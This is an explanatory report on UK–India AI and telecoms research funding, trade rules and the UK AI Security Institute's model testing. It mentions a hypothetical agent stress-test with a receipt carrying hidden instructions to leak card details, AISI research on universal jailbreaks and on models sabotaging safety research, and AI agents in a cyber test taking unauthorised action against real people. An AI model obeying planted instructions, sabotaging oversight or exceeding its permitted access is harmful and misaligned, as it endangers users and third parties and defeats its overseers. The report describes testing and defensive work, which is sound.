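When Narayan arrived in India in December 2026, the Cabinet Office described the two countries' partnership as "driving joint R&D across AI, telecoms, and semiconductors". The clearest public funding for AI is in telecoms, where British and Indian funders have committed £31 million to two programmes since July 2024. Both programmes also cover other subjects, and the announcements don't give AI's share of the money. Some public schemes that predate the TSI also include AI, and universities have set up their own partnerships.

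In most of the public schemes, each country pays its own researchers. A project's British leader applies to one of UKRI's research councils, and its Indian leader applies to a ministry in Delhi. The headline figure is usually either the two budgets added together or the British half, described as "matched" by India. Indian funders can match UKRI's investments by "value, expertise or both", according to UKRI's *UK and India commit to research and innovation collaboration* (2023), so the two countries do not have to contribute equal cash.

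### The £7 million telecoms programme

UKRI and India's Department of Science and Technology (DST) announced a joint telecoms research programme on 24 July 2024, the day the governments launched the TSI. The programme was to fund three or four projects over four years, according to UKRI's *£7 million UK-India telecoms research collaboration announced* (2024). UKRI's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) leads the British side with money from DSIT's International Science Partnerships Fund.

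AI is a small part of the programme. The call for proposals, UKRI's *India-UK joint opportunity in telecommunications research*, mentions it only as an example of the "future services" that networks will carry, alongside e-commerce and cloud computing. The funders did not ask for research on using AI to run a network, but researchers could still have proposed it because the list of subjects was not exhaustive.

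The TSI was only partly responsible for this programme. Applications opened on 16 July 2024, eight days before Lammy's announcement and less than two weeks after Labour came to power, so the funders must have done most of the preparation under the Conservatives. The UK Telecoms Innovation Network (UKTIN, 2024) also wrote a report on future telecoms cooperation with India before the election. Officials had been discussing a technology initiative since 2023 and may have planned the call to fit it. But UKRI and DST hardly needed a new framework to work together, since they had already invested over £50 million in more than 55 joint projects over fifteen years.

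EPSRC offered £3.5 million and DST promised to match it. Individual awards were to be between £800,000 and £1,060,000, according to the version of the call that UKTIN posted. Teams had to start work by 1 February 2025. Both funders said they would publish the results, but a search did not find the winning projects, so it is unclear whether any of them works on AI.

### The researchers who were already working together

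The new projects were to run alongside the UK-India Future Networks Initiative, a group of telecoms researchers led by Gerard Parr of the University of East Anglia. EPSRC gave the initiative £1.4 million in 2021. The Indian Institute of Science (IISc, 2021) reported that the two governments announced it while Liz Truss, then British Foreign Secretary, was visiting India. Parr's links with India go back to an earlier £20 million British research programme, whose members worked with Indian partners for more than ten years.

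In early 2025 EPSRC gave the group another £1.124 million over four years. The British partners are Surrey, Southampton, University College London and King's College London, and the main Indian partners are the Indian Institute of Science and IIT Delhi, according to the University of East Anglia. The award is larger than the maximum in the 2024 call, which suggests that it is separate from the £7 million. The award funds work on 6G, optical cables, undersea links and satellites, and Parr expects the resulting networks to support future AI applications.

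In the first phase, researchers linked Surrey's 5G testbed, a small mobile network built for experiments, to one at the Indian Institute of Science. They made a video call between the countries while George Freeman, then Britain's science minister, was visiting Bangalore. The distance caused a delay, so they had to adjust the "heartbeat", a regular signal that parts of a network exchange to confirm they are still connected. According to the project's entry in a UKRI database, the same lesson could be used for satellite links.

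The entry also lists eight publications, mostly on radio engineering. One of them, the 2022 article "Can Open and AI-Enabled 6G RAN Be Secured?" (RAN means radio access network), is the closest thing to AI security research in any of these telecoms projects. Anyone protecting a network that AI helps to run has to consider how an attacker might mislead the AI. But this is a single article about telecoms security, and the project has a much wider purpose.

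### What would AI do in a mobile network?

A radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the rest of the network. Each site has antennas and radios, usually on a mast or roof, and computers that process the signals. Operators have traditionally bought all of this from one manufacturer, because each manufacturer designed its own connections between the parts. Open RAN replaces those private designs with published specifications, so an operator can use one company's radios with another company's software.

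Rahim Tafazolli, who leads Surrey's part of the Future Networks Initiative, said in a University of Surrey article that Open RAN matters for "vendor diversification". Vendor diversification fits the TSI's concern with who depends on whom for technology. In 2020 Britain decided to remove Huawei's Chinese-made equipment from its 5G networks by the end of 2027, leaving operators heavily dependent on Ericsson and Nokia.

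Mixing suppliers also means that when calls drop, the operator has to find out whose component is at fault, and every extra connection between components gives attackers another target. Laboratories therefore test combinations of equipment before operators buy them. In February 2025 the Indian government's telecoms research centre, C-DOT, signed a memorandum of understanding on Open RAN with SONIC Labs, a British testing laboratory, according to TelecomTalk's *India, UK Strengthen Collaboration in Telecom, AI, 6G, and Space Tech*. That month the Indian High Commission and UKTIN also held a roundtable on telecoms under the TSI. Participants included BT and Ericsson, according to FII News' *Pact focuses on Open RAN-related policy*.

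Open RAN makes it easier to add AI to a network. The design includes a controller, software that collects measurements from many base stations and adjusts their settings. Different companies can write applications for it. One application might learn when traffic in a business district falls in the evening and switch off some radios to save electricity, while another might predict where a crowd leaving a stadium will need capacity.

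In an AI-native network, engineers would go further and build machine learning into the basic handling of signals. When a phone signal bounces off several buildings on its way to the mast, the receiver has to estimate how the signal was distorted before it can recover the data. Conventional receivers do this with formulas based on the physics of radio waves. An AI-native receiver could instead use a neural network trained on large numbers of real or simulated signals, which might do better where the formulas are inaccurate.

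Engineers could use the same approach to decide which phone transmits when, or to find and repair faults, until the network largely manages itself. UKRI lists "AI-native" and "autonomous" technologies together as one of eight big challenges in its plans for British telecoms research hubs.

A network like this would raise its own safety questions. A neural network that works well in the city where engineers trained it might work badly in a mountain valley, and a failure could cut people off from the emergency services. Testing for such failures would be useful AI safety research, although quite different from frontier testing. The published descriptions of the UK–India programmes do not list it as a subject. Their work covers cybersecurity to protect networks and AI to improve network performance.

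### The Connectivity and Innovation Centre

The India–UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre is the governments' largest AI-related research commitment under the TSI. In October 2025 the two countries promised it £24 million over four years, or about £6 million a year. UKRI's partner for the centre is India's Department of Telecommunications, whereas its partner in the 2024 programme was DST.

In its launch notice, the UK government calls this "initial" funding and does not say how much each country will pay or how much each of the centre's three themes will get. If the themes shared the money equally, AI would get about £2 million a year from the two countries combined. By comparison, UKRI is offering between £6.6 million and £24.7 million for each of its British telecoms hubs, so a single hub could receive as much as the whole UK–India centre.

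For the AI theme, the governments want researchers to use "advanced AI tools to optimise networks, improve efficiency, and unlock new services". The second theme is non-terrestrial networks, which use satellites or aircraft to reach rural areas, and the third is telecoms cybersecurity. The centre is supposed to take ideas from university research through laboratory tests and field trials to the market. C-DOT and SONIC Labs' memorandum came with a plan for joint centres on AI in telecoms, telecoms cybersecurity and digital twins, which are software replicas of networks. The new centre covers the first two and probably grew out of that plan.

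The governments chose the four-year period because they expect the main technical and commercial features of 6G to take shape during it. Some of the money is for joint work on global technical standards. Early research in this area can be very profitable, because manufacturers worldwide may have to pay to use a company's invention if it becomes part of a standard.

BT, Ericsson and Nokia "plan to directly contribute" to the research, according to the UK government page on the centre, which does not specify whether they will provide cash, staff or equipment. Ericsson and Nokia are a slightly odd choice for a programme that also promises open, interoperable systems, since Open RAN's supporters want operators to depend less on these two companies. But new network technology would be hard to bring to market without the large manufacturers.

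The governments have been slow to open the centre's funding to companies. In July 2026, nine months after the launch, they were still only planning to issue funding calls for joint research by British and Indian companies, according to Innovate UK's *Global Business Innovation Programme* (2026). Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that supports business innovation, was inviting small British telecoms companies to visit India that autumn to find the partners they would need for a bid. It offered to pay for travel and accommodation but not for research.

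The last workshop in that programme is due in January 2027, so companies may not start joint research until well into the centre's second year. The £24 million is a public commitment, but web and news searches up to early December 2026 found no awards from the centre. Those searches could have missed grants to universities.

### AI in older public programmes

Britain and India funded some AI research together before the TSI, but less than the announcements might suggest. In April 2023 UKRI committed £16 million to four joint programmes, with matching support from India. UKRI said they covered earthquakes, animal health and artificial intelligence, but only one of the four programme descriptions mentions AI.

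That programme is a £3.3 million partnership between Britain's Science and Technology Facilities Council and India's Department of Atomic Energy to develop skills and technologies for large scientific facilities. It covers AI and machine learning, bio-imaging and particle accelerators. Researchers at these facilities might use AI to pick out rare events in huge amounts of data. AI's share of the £16 million was therefore about a fifth at most, and probably much less. The money outside this programme went to livestock disease, industrial research and natural hazards such as landslides.

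The two countries signed their research memorandum at the same meeting. According to the UK government's *UK and India sign landmark research agreement*, it was meant to help Indian funders work with Britain's International Science Partnerships Fund, which started with £119 million for cooperation with countries worldwide. The same fund later paid for the British side of the £7 million telecoms programme and the second phase of Parr's network. The first research money announced alongside the TSI therefore came from an existing fund.

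The UK-India Education and Research Initiative has supported more than 25,000 academic exchanges since 2006, according to the British Council, which invited British universities to apply for its fourth phase by 15 February 2024. One part of that phase was for joint research on semiconductors, advanced computing, AI and next-generation communications. Three of those subjects became TSI fields five months later, so the governments had already begun to steer academic exchanges towards the same technologies. The invitation does not give a budget or specify the kind of AI research, so a study of AI safety would presumably have been eligible.

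### The Alan Turing Institute and the expert report

It is unclear whether the 2024 promises to link the Alan Turing Institute with Indian AI centres and to commission an expert report on AI were kept. Neither the funders' accounts of the telecoms programmes nor Imperial College London's account of its work in India names the Turing as a partner. But the institute may have made its own agreements with Indian researchers, and governments don't always publish the reports they commission. The Turing's records and DSIT's contracts would be the places to check.

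A report on AI could have been useful. UKTIN's study gave officials an outside view of opportunities in telecoms within months of the TSI's launch, and the governments have since committed the most money to telecoms. The study may not have caused the funding, since telecoms already had an established group of researchers and funders. But a joint AI programme would have been harder to design without deciding which British and Indian strengths to combine.

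### What have universities arranged for themselves?

Imperial College London presented several of its AI partnerships in India at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The largest is a £5.3 million project to adapt an AI-enabled mental health programme for adolescent girls in rural India and offer it to more of them, according to Johns in *Imperial strengthens India partnerships at global AI summit*. Johns doesn't name the funder. The sum is close to what the two governments plan to spend on the Connectivity and Innovation Centre in a year.

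Imperial is also working with the Thapar Institute of Engineering and Technology, Surrey and the Royal College of Art on models that simulate and predict air pollution in northern India. Some of these will be foundation models, which learn from large amounts of data and can then be adapted to different tasks. They will also use the physics of how pollution spreads. The work is meant to inform health and policy decisions.

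AI is less central to two energy partnerships. In one, Imperial and an Indian foundation bring researchers, regulators and companies together to discuss how AI and digital grids could speed up the move to clean energy. The other, with IIT Bombay, Tata Power and technology companies, tests whether smart devices can shift electricity use to times when the supply is cleanest, though it is unclear how much AI the devices contain.

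Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropic organisation, supports fellowships at Imperial for scientists who use AI in their research. The Indian partners are the Indian Institute of Science and the National Centre for Biological Sciences. One fellow uses AI in molecular biology, and another studies genetic variation in wild animals to help conservationists.

Imperial's own fund for joint projects, the India Connect Fund, is far smaller. It gives up to £5,000 per project, which can pay for a workshop, a small experiment or a few visits (Johns, 2024, *New funding to strengthen UK-India science*). AI is one of many eligible subjects, along with antimicrobial resistance and green hydrogen. One of the first grants helped researchers from Imperial and IIT Bombay develop cheaper ways to monitor patients' arm movements remotely. They worked in each other's laboratories and ran trials with healthy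 volunteers.

Duncan reports in *India Connect Fund selects latest round of UK-India research projects* that the fund selected ten projects in its third year. If the limit was still £5,000 per project, the round cost at most £50,000. One project, with IIT Kanpur, concerns conversational agents for health. Its researchers may well check whether a chatbot gives patients dangerous advice, but their subject is healthcare.

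Johns does not mention the TSI in either article, and universities don't need it to find Indian partners. Imperial's academics published 2,150 papers across all subjects with colleagues at 468 Indian institutions between 2020 and 2025.

### How many of these links study AI safety?

The table covers the links above and the September 2024 workshop that Responsible AI UK held with IIT Madras. It leaves out the Joint Centre for AI, whose projects nobody has named, and the UK AI Security Institute's grants for alignment research.

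| Link | Money | Connection with the TSI | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Networks Initiative | £1.4m, then £1.124m, from EPSRC | Older | Telecoms |
| UKRI–DST telecoms programme | £7m from both countries | Announced with it | Telecoms |
| C-DOT and SONIC Labs | No sum given | Later; same telecoms priorities | Open RAN |
| Connectivity and Innovation Centre | £24m from both countries | Part of it | AI in networks, satellites, cybersecurity |
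| Facilities council and Department of Atomic Energy | £3.3m from UKRI, matched by India | Older | AI and other tools for science |
| Education and Research Initiative, AI strand | No sum given | Older | Any AI research |
| Responsible AI workshop | No sum given | Separate | Responsible AI |
| India Connect Fund | Up to £5,000 per project from Imperial | Separate | Health, climate, new technologies |
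| Mental health programme | £5.3m, funder not named | Separate | AI in healthcare |
| Air pollution models | No sum given | Separate | AI in environmental science |
| Energy partnerships | No sum given | Separate | Cleaner electricity |
| AI in science fellowships | Schmidt Sciences, no sum given | Separate | AI in biology |

None of the twelve has the safety of AI systems as its stated main subject. Ten are about telecoms or use technology, often AI, for another purpose. The workshop was about responsible AI. The Education and Research Initiative could have funded safety research, but its invitation does not show whether it did.

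This count does not cover all UK–India research. Press offices prefer to publicise projects that help patients or clean the air, so a paper on AI safety by two academics in London and Bangalore might never get a press release. Some of Imperial's 2,150 joint papers could be on AI safety. The count is more informative about large public programmes, because funders normally announce them and describe their purpose.

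## What do the trade deal, business pilots and the fraud agreement add?

Companies joined the cooperation later than universities. The UK–India AI Adoption Accelerator pairs British AI tools with Indian companies willing to try them. Narayan announced its four winners on 3 December 2026. The Cabinet Office called the selection a "Dragon's Den-style competition", after the television programme in which entrepreneurs pitch to investors. It did not name the judges or say how many companies applied.

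| British developer | Indian partner | What the tool is for |
|---|---|---|
| Disseqt AI | CRED | Stress-testing, monitoring and governing AI agents |
| Exception | Infosys | AI agents for regulated industries such as finance |
| Vortex IQ | HCL | Finding money that a company has earned but not collected |
| Network Science | HCL | Connecting over 100 company systems with several AI models |

The accelerator is supporting the pilots, according to Webindia123's *UK AI Minister announces partnerships between 4 British AI developers* (2026), but that support could be funding or only introductions. No public source found so far gives a budget, start date or length for any pilot.

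Three of the pilots are mainly about efficiency. Exception's agents are supposed to cut operating costs. In a bank, one might collect the documents for a loan application and draft a decision for an employee to approve. Vortex IQ's tool looks for "revenue leakage", as when a customer upgrades a service but the billing system keeps charging the old price. Network Science wants to create a secure "enterprise brain". An employee could presumably ask it why an order is late and get an answer drawn from the sales, stock and delivery systems. It would need to be secure because an attacker who took control of it might reach every system connected to it.

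Infosys and HCL sell IT services worldwide, so a successful pilot could lead to much wider use of these tools. But the pilots have only just been announced, and there are no results yet.

The Indian government's support is clearer for the student hackathon announced the same day, which it helped launch. The Cabinet Office names no Indian ministry behind the accelerator. The company involved in the hackathon is Eros Innovation, an Indian AI and media firm, and the winners will also get mentoring.

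### How would a company stress-test an AI agent?

Disseqt's pilot is the closest of the four to AI safety. Disseqt's partner, CRED, is a financial technology company best known for its app for paying credit card bills. Disseqt sells AI assurance, which means gathering evidence that an AI system works as its owner intends and checking that it continues to do so. The Cabinet Office does not describe the methods the two companies will try, but a made-up example shows what such work usually involves.

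Suppose CRED wanted an agent to handle payment complaints, with access to customers' accounts and the power to issue refunds. In a stress test, engineers would give the agent difficult cases in a copy of the system where no real money moves. One customer might claim the same refund twice. Another might send a receipt containing hidden instructions to reveal someone else's card details. The engineers would run each case many times, because an agent might behave badly in only one run out of ten.

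Monitoring starts once the agent deals with real customers. Software logs each step the agent takes, such as opening an account or approving a payment, and alerts an employee to unusual activity, such as a sudden tripling of refunds. Governance means deciding what the agent may do alone, which refunds need a person's approval, who can switch it off and who is responsible for its mistakes.

A government testing frontier models wants to know what a model could help anyone do, while CRED needs to know whether one agent, with particular instructions and access, is safe to use with its customers. Disseqt could reasonably approve a payments agent whose underlying model contained a lot of information about making pathogens, as long as customers could not extract it, but a government tester would want to find out exactly what that information was.

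Access also differs, because CRED can open its own agent to Disseqt and fix what Disseqt finds. But if the agent runs on another company's model, neither of them may be able to inspect or change that model. CRED may also keep the results to itself, so other financial companies might never hear about a failure that could affect them.

Some techniques for testing a payments agent also work on a frontier model, since hidden instructions can mislead both. The pilot could therefore add to India's expertise in testing AI, but it would not give an Indian public body access to an unreleased model.

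### AI in the trade agreement

CRED can let Disseqt examine its agent under a contract. A regulator often has to rely on legal powers instead, and the UK–India Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) restricts one of them. The two governments signed CETA on 24 July 2025, the day they published Vision 2035. It came into force on 15 July 2026, according to an update to *UK-India CETA Chapter 12* (2025), the UK Department for Business and Trade's page on the digital trade chapter.

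CETA is a treaty, unlike the TSI texts. Article 12.17 covers emerging technologies, which the chapter defines to include AI. Both countries must "endeavour" to develop policies for the "trusted, safe, and responsible use" of these technologies. They must also try to cooperate on them, and the suggested subjects include technical standards, algorithmic transparency and "unintended biases". Vision 2035's promises on AI don't mention bias, so its inclusion in a trade agreement signed on the same day is a little surprising.

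These obligations are weak, however, because "endeavour" only means try, and the list of subjects is optional. Officials who exchanged a few documents about AI rules could argue that they had complied.

CETA also has an innovation chapter, which sets up an Innovation Working Group. The group may discuss future regulatory approaches (Department for Business and Trade, 2025), so officials could raise AI assurance there. The trade body techUK criticised the chapter in *UK–India Free Trade Agreement* (2025) for having no binding commitments, deliverables or timelines.

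The same article criticises the agreement for not guaranteeing free data flows or preventing governments from requiring companies to store data locally. Jitin Prasada, an Indian commerce minister, confirmed to parliament that it has no provisions on data localisation, according to Rediff's *India-UK Trade Pact*. This could affect a company like Disseqt, which might need real customer records to test an Indian company's agent. If either country later accepts rules on data flows in a trade deal with another partner, the other can request talks on equivalent terms.

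### Can a regulator still demand source code?

Under Article 12.15, neither government may require access to the source code (the instructions programmers write) of software owned by a person or company from the other country. The ban covers algorithms in the code but not prose descriptions of them, so a regulator could still demand a written explanation of how a lending program ranks applicants.

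India had never accepted such a rule before, according to ORF America's *India-UK Trade Deal Sets a New Benchmark for India's Digital Trade*. India's 2019 draft e-commerce policy favoured keeping the right to request source code, partly to help the country acquire technology.

The treaty's ban on demanding code is wider on its face than two accounts of it suggest. techUK quotes a version, which it calls Article 12.7, that applies only when a government makes access a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software. Prasada similarly described a ban on demanding code as a condition for conducting business. Article 12.15 of the treaty doesn't limit the ban in this way.

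But it has a broad exception. Regulators, courts and designated conformity assessment bodies, which check products against standards, can require a company to make its code available for an investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case. A footnote extends the exception to requirements that promote algorithmic accountability. If a British company's lending software seemed to discriminate against women in Pune, an Indian regulator with the necessary domestic powers could demand the code but would have to protect it from unauthorised disclosure.

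It is less clear whether a government could make every AI developer hand over source code before launching a product. "Inspection" and "examination" might cover routine checks, and the reference to conformity assessment bodies supports that reading, because these bodies often check products before sale. A company could reply that the exception applies only to specific cases. *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024), a policy brief from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, argues more generally against settling on such clauses too early, because nobody yet knows what effective auditing of complex AI systems will look like or how much developers will need to disclose.

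CETA's digital trade chapter does not apply to public procurement, so a ministry could insist on seeing an AI system's code before buying it. The agreement's general exceptions also let each country protect its essential security interests, including critical public infrastructure, as India's Department of Commerce explains in *India UK CETA Synopsis of Key Chapters* (2025).

The ban probably makes little difference to frontier testing. Testers learn about a model mostly by giving it tasks and studying what it does, which doesn't require source code. Those who look inside a model are mainly interested in its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, and Article 12.15 does not mention weights. The ban also protects only British-owned software in India and Indian-owned software in Britain, while most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Developers can still choose to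 give access. CETA does not prevent the two countries from testing frontier models together, but it gives neither a new power to demand access to one.

### The agreement on digital fraud

On 14 September 2026 the British High Commission and the Cellular Operators Association of India (COAI), the mobile operators' trade body, signed a memorandum of understanding on using AI against fraud, according to Business Standard's *COAI, British High Commission sign pact on AI, digital trust, connectivity* (2026). The chairman of India's telecoms regulator, Anil Kumar Lahoti, spoke at the event, but the article does not list the regulator or any Indian ministry as a party.

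The memorandum provides a framework for sharing knowledge and cooperating on digital fraud that affects both countries, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt, Indian mobile operators partner to tackle digital fraud*. Ben Mellor, the acting British High Commissioner, said it began with "a defined public interest problem rather than a broad declaration of intent". Britain has a direct interest in that problem. The fraud minister, Lord Hanson, said in the UK government's *New disruption unit launched in crackdown on fraud* that scam compounds had multiplied in India, China, Southeast Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe.

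Mellor argued that AI could help institutions recognise patterns of harm early instead of reacting to one incident at a time. Mobile operators are well placed to do this because they can see how a phone number is used without listening to its calls. In a presentation, *Combating Fraud*, Sanjay Kumar, an official at the Indian regulator, listed some signals of spam, including "velocity" (presumably how fast a number makes calls), frequent changes of SIM card and the typical patterns of automated calling (Kumar, 2026). A badly designed filter could cut off honest people, such as delivery drivers, who also make many short calls to strangers.

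Kumar was describing Indian practice, not the memorandum with Britain. Under the memorandum, Indian operators might explain their filters to British ones, or the reverse. No public source found so far shows the two sides exchanging call records or building a joint detection system. Separately, India's telecoms department and securities regulator agreed in April 2026 to work together against the misuse of telecoms in investment scams, according to the Press Information Bureau (2026).

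The fraud memorandum appears to be separate from the TSI. Business Standard does not mention the initiative, and a trade association cannot make commitments for the Indian government. The subjects are related, though, since the two governments have discussed using AI against telecoms fraud in talks that also covered the Connectivity and Innovation Centre.

### What did industry ask for?

Much of the business programme resembles what techUK and the Confederation of Indian Industry had requested in their joint paper *Securing the Future*, published in July 2025. The paper makes five recommendations on AI.

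| Request | What has happened since | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A shared approach to AI governance and assurance | General promises in CETA; no shared scheme found | No record |
| Events where small technology companies meet large buyers | The accelerator; visits to Britain by Indian start-ups | Largely |
| Joint accelerators, hackathons and the bias platform promised in 2024 | Accelerator and hackathon announced; no platform found | Partly |
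| Joint PhDs, fellowships and easier visas for AI specialists | Nothing found | No record |
| Indian investors in an Innovate UK funding programme | Nothing found | No record |

The second request was for "reverse pitching", in which big companies typically present their problems and small ones offer solutions. The trade bodies wanted British companies to agree contracts with Indian customers before entering the market, and to settle who would be responsible for complying with Indian data rules. The accelerator does something similar by giving each British developer a named Indian partner.

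The governments wanted Indian start-ups to have the same chance in Britain. A delegation of Indian founders visited in June 2026 to discuss AI partnerships (Khanna, *India And UK Startup Ecosystems Explore AI Collaboration*, 2026). Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, took another group to London Tech Week (IANS, *Nasscom launches InnoTrek UK 2026 to help Indian DeepTech startups expand globally*, 2026). Nasscom ran that programme itself, so the governments deserve little credit for it.

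Some of the paper's wider requests would also affect AI companies. The trade bodies wanted industry and government to hold a formal dialogue at each six-monthly TSI review, with agreed performance targets. They also wanted easier export licensing, because British companies selling controlled technology to India often need a separate licence for each sale. Officials aim to decide on each application within 60 days. No record of either change has been found.

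The request for a shared approach to assurance is the most relevant to AI safety, and it resembles the 2024 promise to make the two countries' AI governance frameworks more interoperable. The trade bodies wanted the joint AI centre to develop this approach with an existing Responsible and Trustworthy AI Working Group, but the paper gives no details about the group. Disseqt's pilot might produce methods that the shared approach could use, but regulators would not have to accept results from a trial inside one company.

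The trade bodies also wanted the shared approach to focus on "demonstrated and systemic AI harms". That focus suits a company selling lending software better than it suits frontier testing, which is meant to find dangers before they cause harm. None of the five AI recommendations mentions frontier testing or either country's AI safety institute.

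## What does the UK AI Security Institute test, and what does it share with other countries?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models and studies how to make them safer. It has over 100 technical staff and says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks. Much of its work is available to any government, so an Indian ministry can read its published results and download its software. AISI shares other things, such as the details of dangerous tests, only with chosen partners.

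In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British government said the institute would not declare any AI system "safe" or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. It also promised to share test results with other countries "where advanced AI models will be deployed", provided that it could do so safely and appropriately. India clearly qualifies, but Britain can withhold results that it judges unsafe or inappropriate to share.

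### Access depends on goodwill

The AI Security Institute (AISI) needs a developer's help to test a model before release or with its safeguards off. Developers usually add filters that block dangerous requests, and testers whose requests are blocked learn little about what the model could do for a criminal who got past the filters. AISI describes itself as a "trusted testing partner" that can switch these filters off.

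*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that no law obliges companies to cooperate with the institute. Citing press reports, it says the White House asked American developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Britain therefore probably couldn't promise another country access to an unreleased American model on its own authority.

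### What does the institute test for?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. In the simplest tests, a model answers hundreds of questions and is scored automatically. In harder ones, an AI agent gets tools and a long task, such as breaking into a computer network.

The institute tests AI models on biology and chemistry to find out whether they would help someone make a weapon. In October 2026 it published two studies of specialised biological AI tools, which it summarises on its blog. One tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild such a tool from limited information. If they can, a developer gains less by restricting access to the original. The other examined protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The removal worked, but further training could undo it.

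The institute also tries to break AI models' safeguards. In February 2026 it described an automated way to produce "universal jailbreaks", inputs that get many different forbidden requests past a model's defences. Other researchers there examine whether models might act against their users' wishes, for instance by sabotaging safety research. In July 2026, AI agents in one of the institute's cyber tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and the institute has since tightened the security of its test systems.

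Much of the software behind these tests is free. The institute released Inspect, its framework for building and running evaluations, in 2024, and more of its research tools in June 2026. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A new institute in any country could start with Inspect and focus on questions that matter locally. It would still need people who know what to test and enough computing power to run the tests.

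### The Zero Energy test

The institute's hardest published cyber test, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a simulated network on which testers can run attacks without harming anyone. It imitates the systems of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Experts spent five months building it with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. The builders followed good security practice and did not plant a way in, so a model had to find weaknesses they had not intended.

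AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

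Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that favoured the attacker: the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result does not mean that a customer with the public version could break into a real company. But GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages and still failed, so they can't explain the whole result.

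In April 2026 the institute reported on an easier range, The Last Ones, which involves a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Eight months later, two models could reliably break into Zero Energy, a much better defended network that the institute had expected to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). A foreign government last briefed in April would have a badly outdated picture of what models can do.

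The published account of the Zero Energy result is enough for a ministry in another country to warn that country's banks and power companies. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. That advice applies equally well to Indian organisations. To repeat the test, a foreign institute would need a copy of the range and a version of the model without its safeguards. It could also borrow British staff or methods to build its own range.

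Institutes have good reasons not to publish everything. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) outlines the Canadian institute's argument for being open about methods while using "selective disclosure" for sensitive material, such as cyber test data and ways round safeguards. Criminals could use that material. If test questions ended up in a model's training data, the model might learn the answers, and its later scores would mean little.

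### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The new name was meant to reflect its work on weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute also got a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

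That changed the institute's stated remit. In 2023 the government had listed "biased outputs" and "systemic discrimination" among the subjects the institute would evaluate. Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah's committee that the technology department would deal with bias instead, through its work on AI assurance and a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The risk of people losing control of advanced AI stayed within the institute's remit.

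In practice the change was probably smaller. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its first technical report, in May 2024, had already concentrated on cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, agents and safeguards. Since the change of name, the institute has still published some research on social questions, such as political persuasion and chatbots that flatter their users.

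The AI Security Institute's new remit separated bias from other AI dangers, which the TSI might have addressed together. From February 2025, an official who wanted to keep the 2024 promises on bias would have had to look elsewhere in the British government, because the institute, which had the testing expertise, was working on the other dangers.

### Agreements with other governments

The April test of Claude Mythos Preview attracted foreign interest. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, told reporters that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Reuters named France, Germany and Canada as examples of the "middle powers" that Britain would work with. The institute had already agreed in February 2024 to do safety research with Inria, the French national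 institute for digital science.

The UK's most extensive agreement is with the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the two governments planned in an April 2024 memorandum to develop a common approach to testing, carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, and explore staff exchanges. AISI's summary adds that they would "share model access". By the end of that year, the two countries' AI safety institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

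They worked together again in July 2026 to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the results a week after the model came out. In one part of the test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, whereas the most capable models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the range once in ten attempts. CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

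The Kimi K3 test also shows that joint testing doesn't always require privileged access. Moonshot AI had already released the model and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July, so an institute with the right skills could have taken part even if it had no ties to OpenAI or Anthropic.

**Canada.** In May 2024 Britain and Canada promised to "put measures in place" for professional exchanges and secondments, and to share computing resources, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. The British institute would share its priority access to a national supercomputing programme for joint research.

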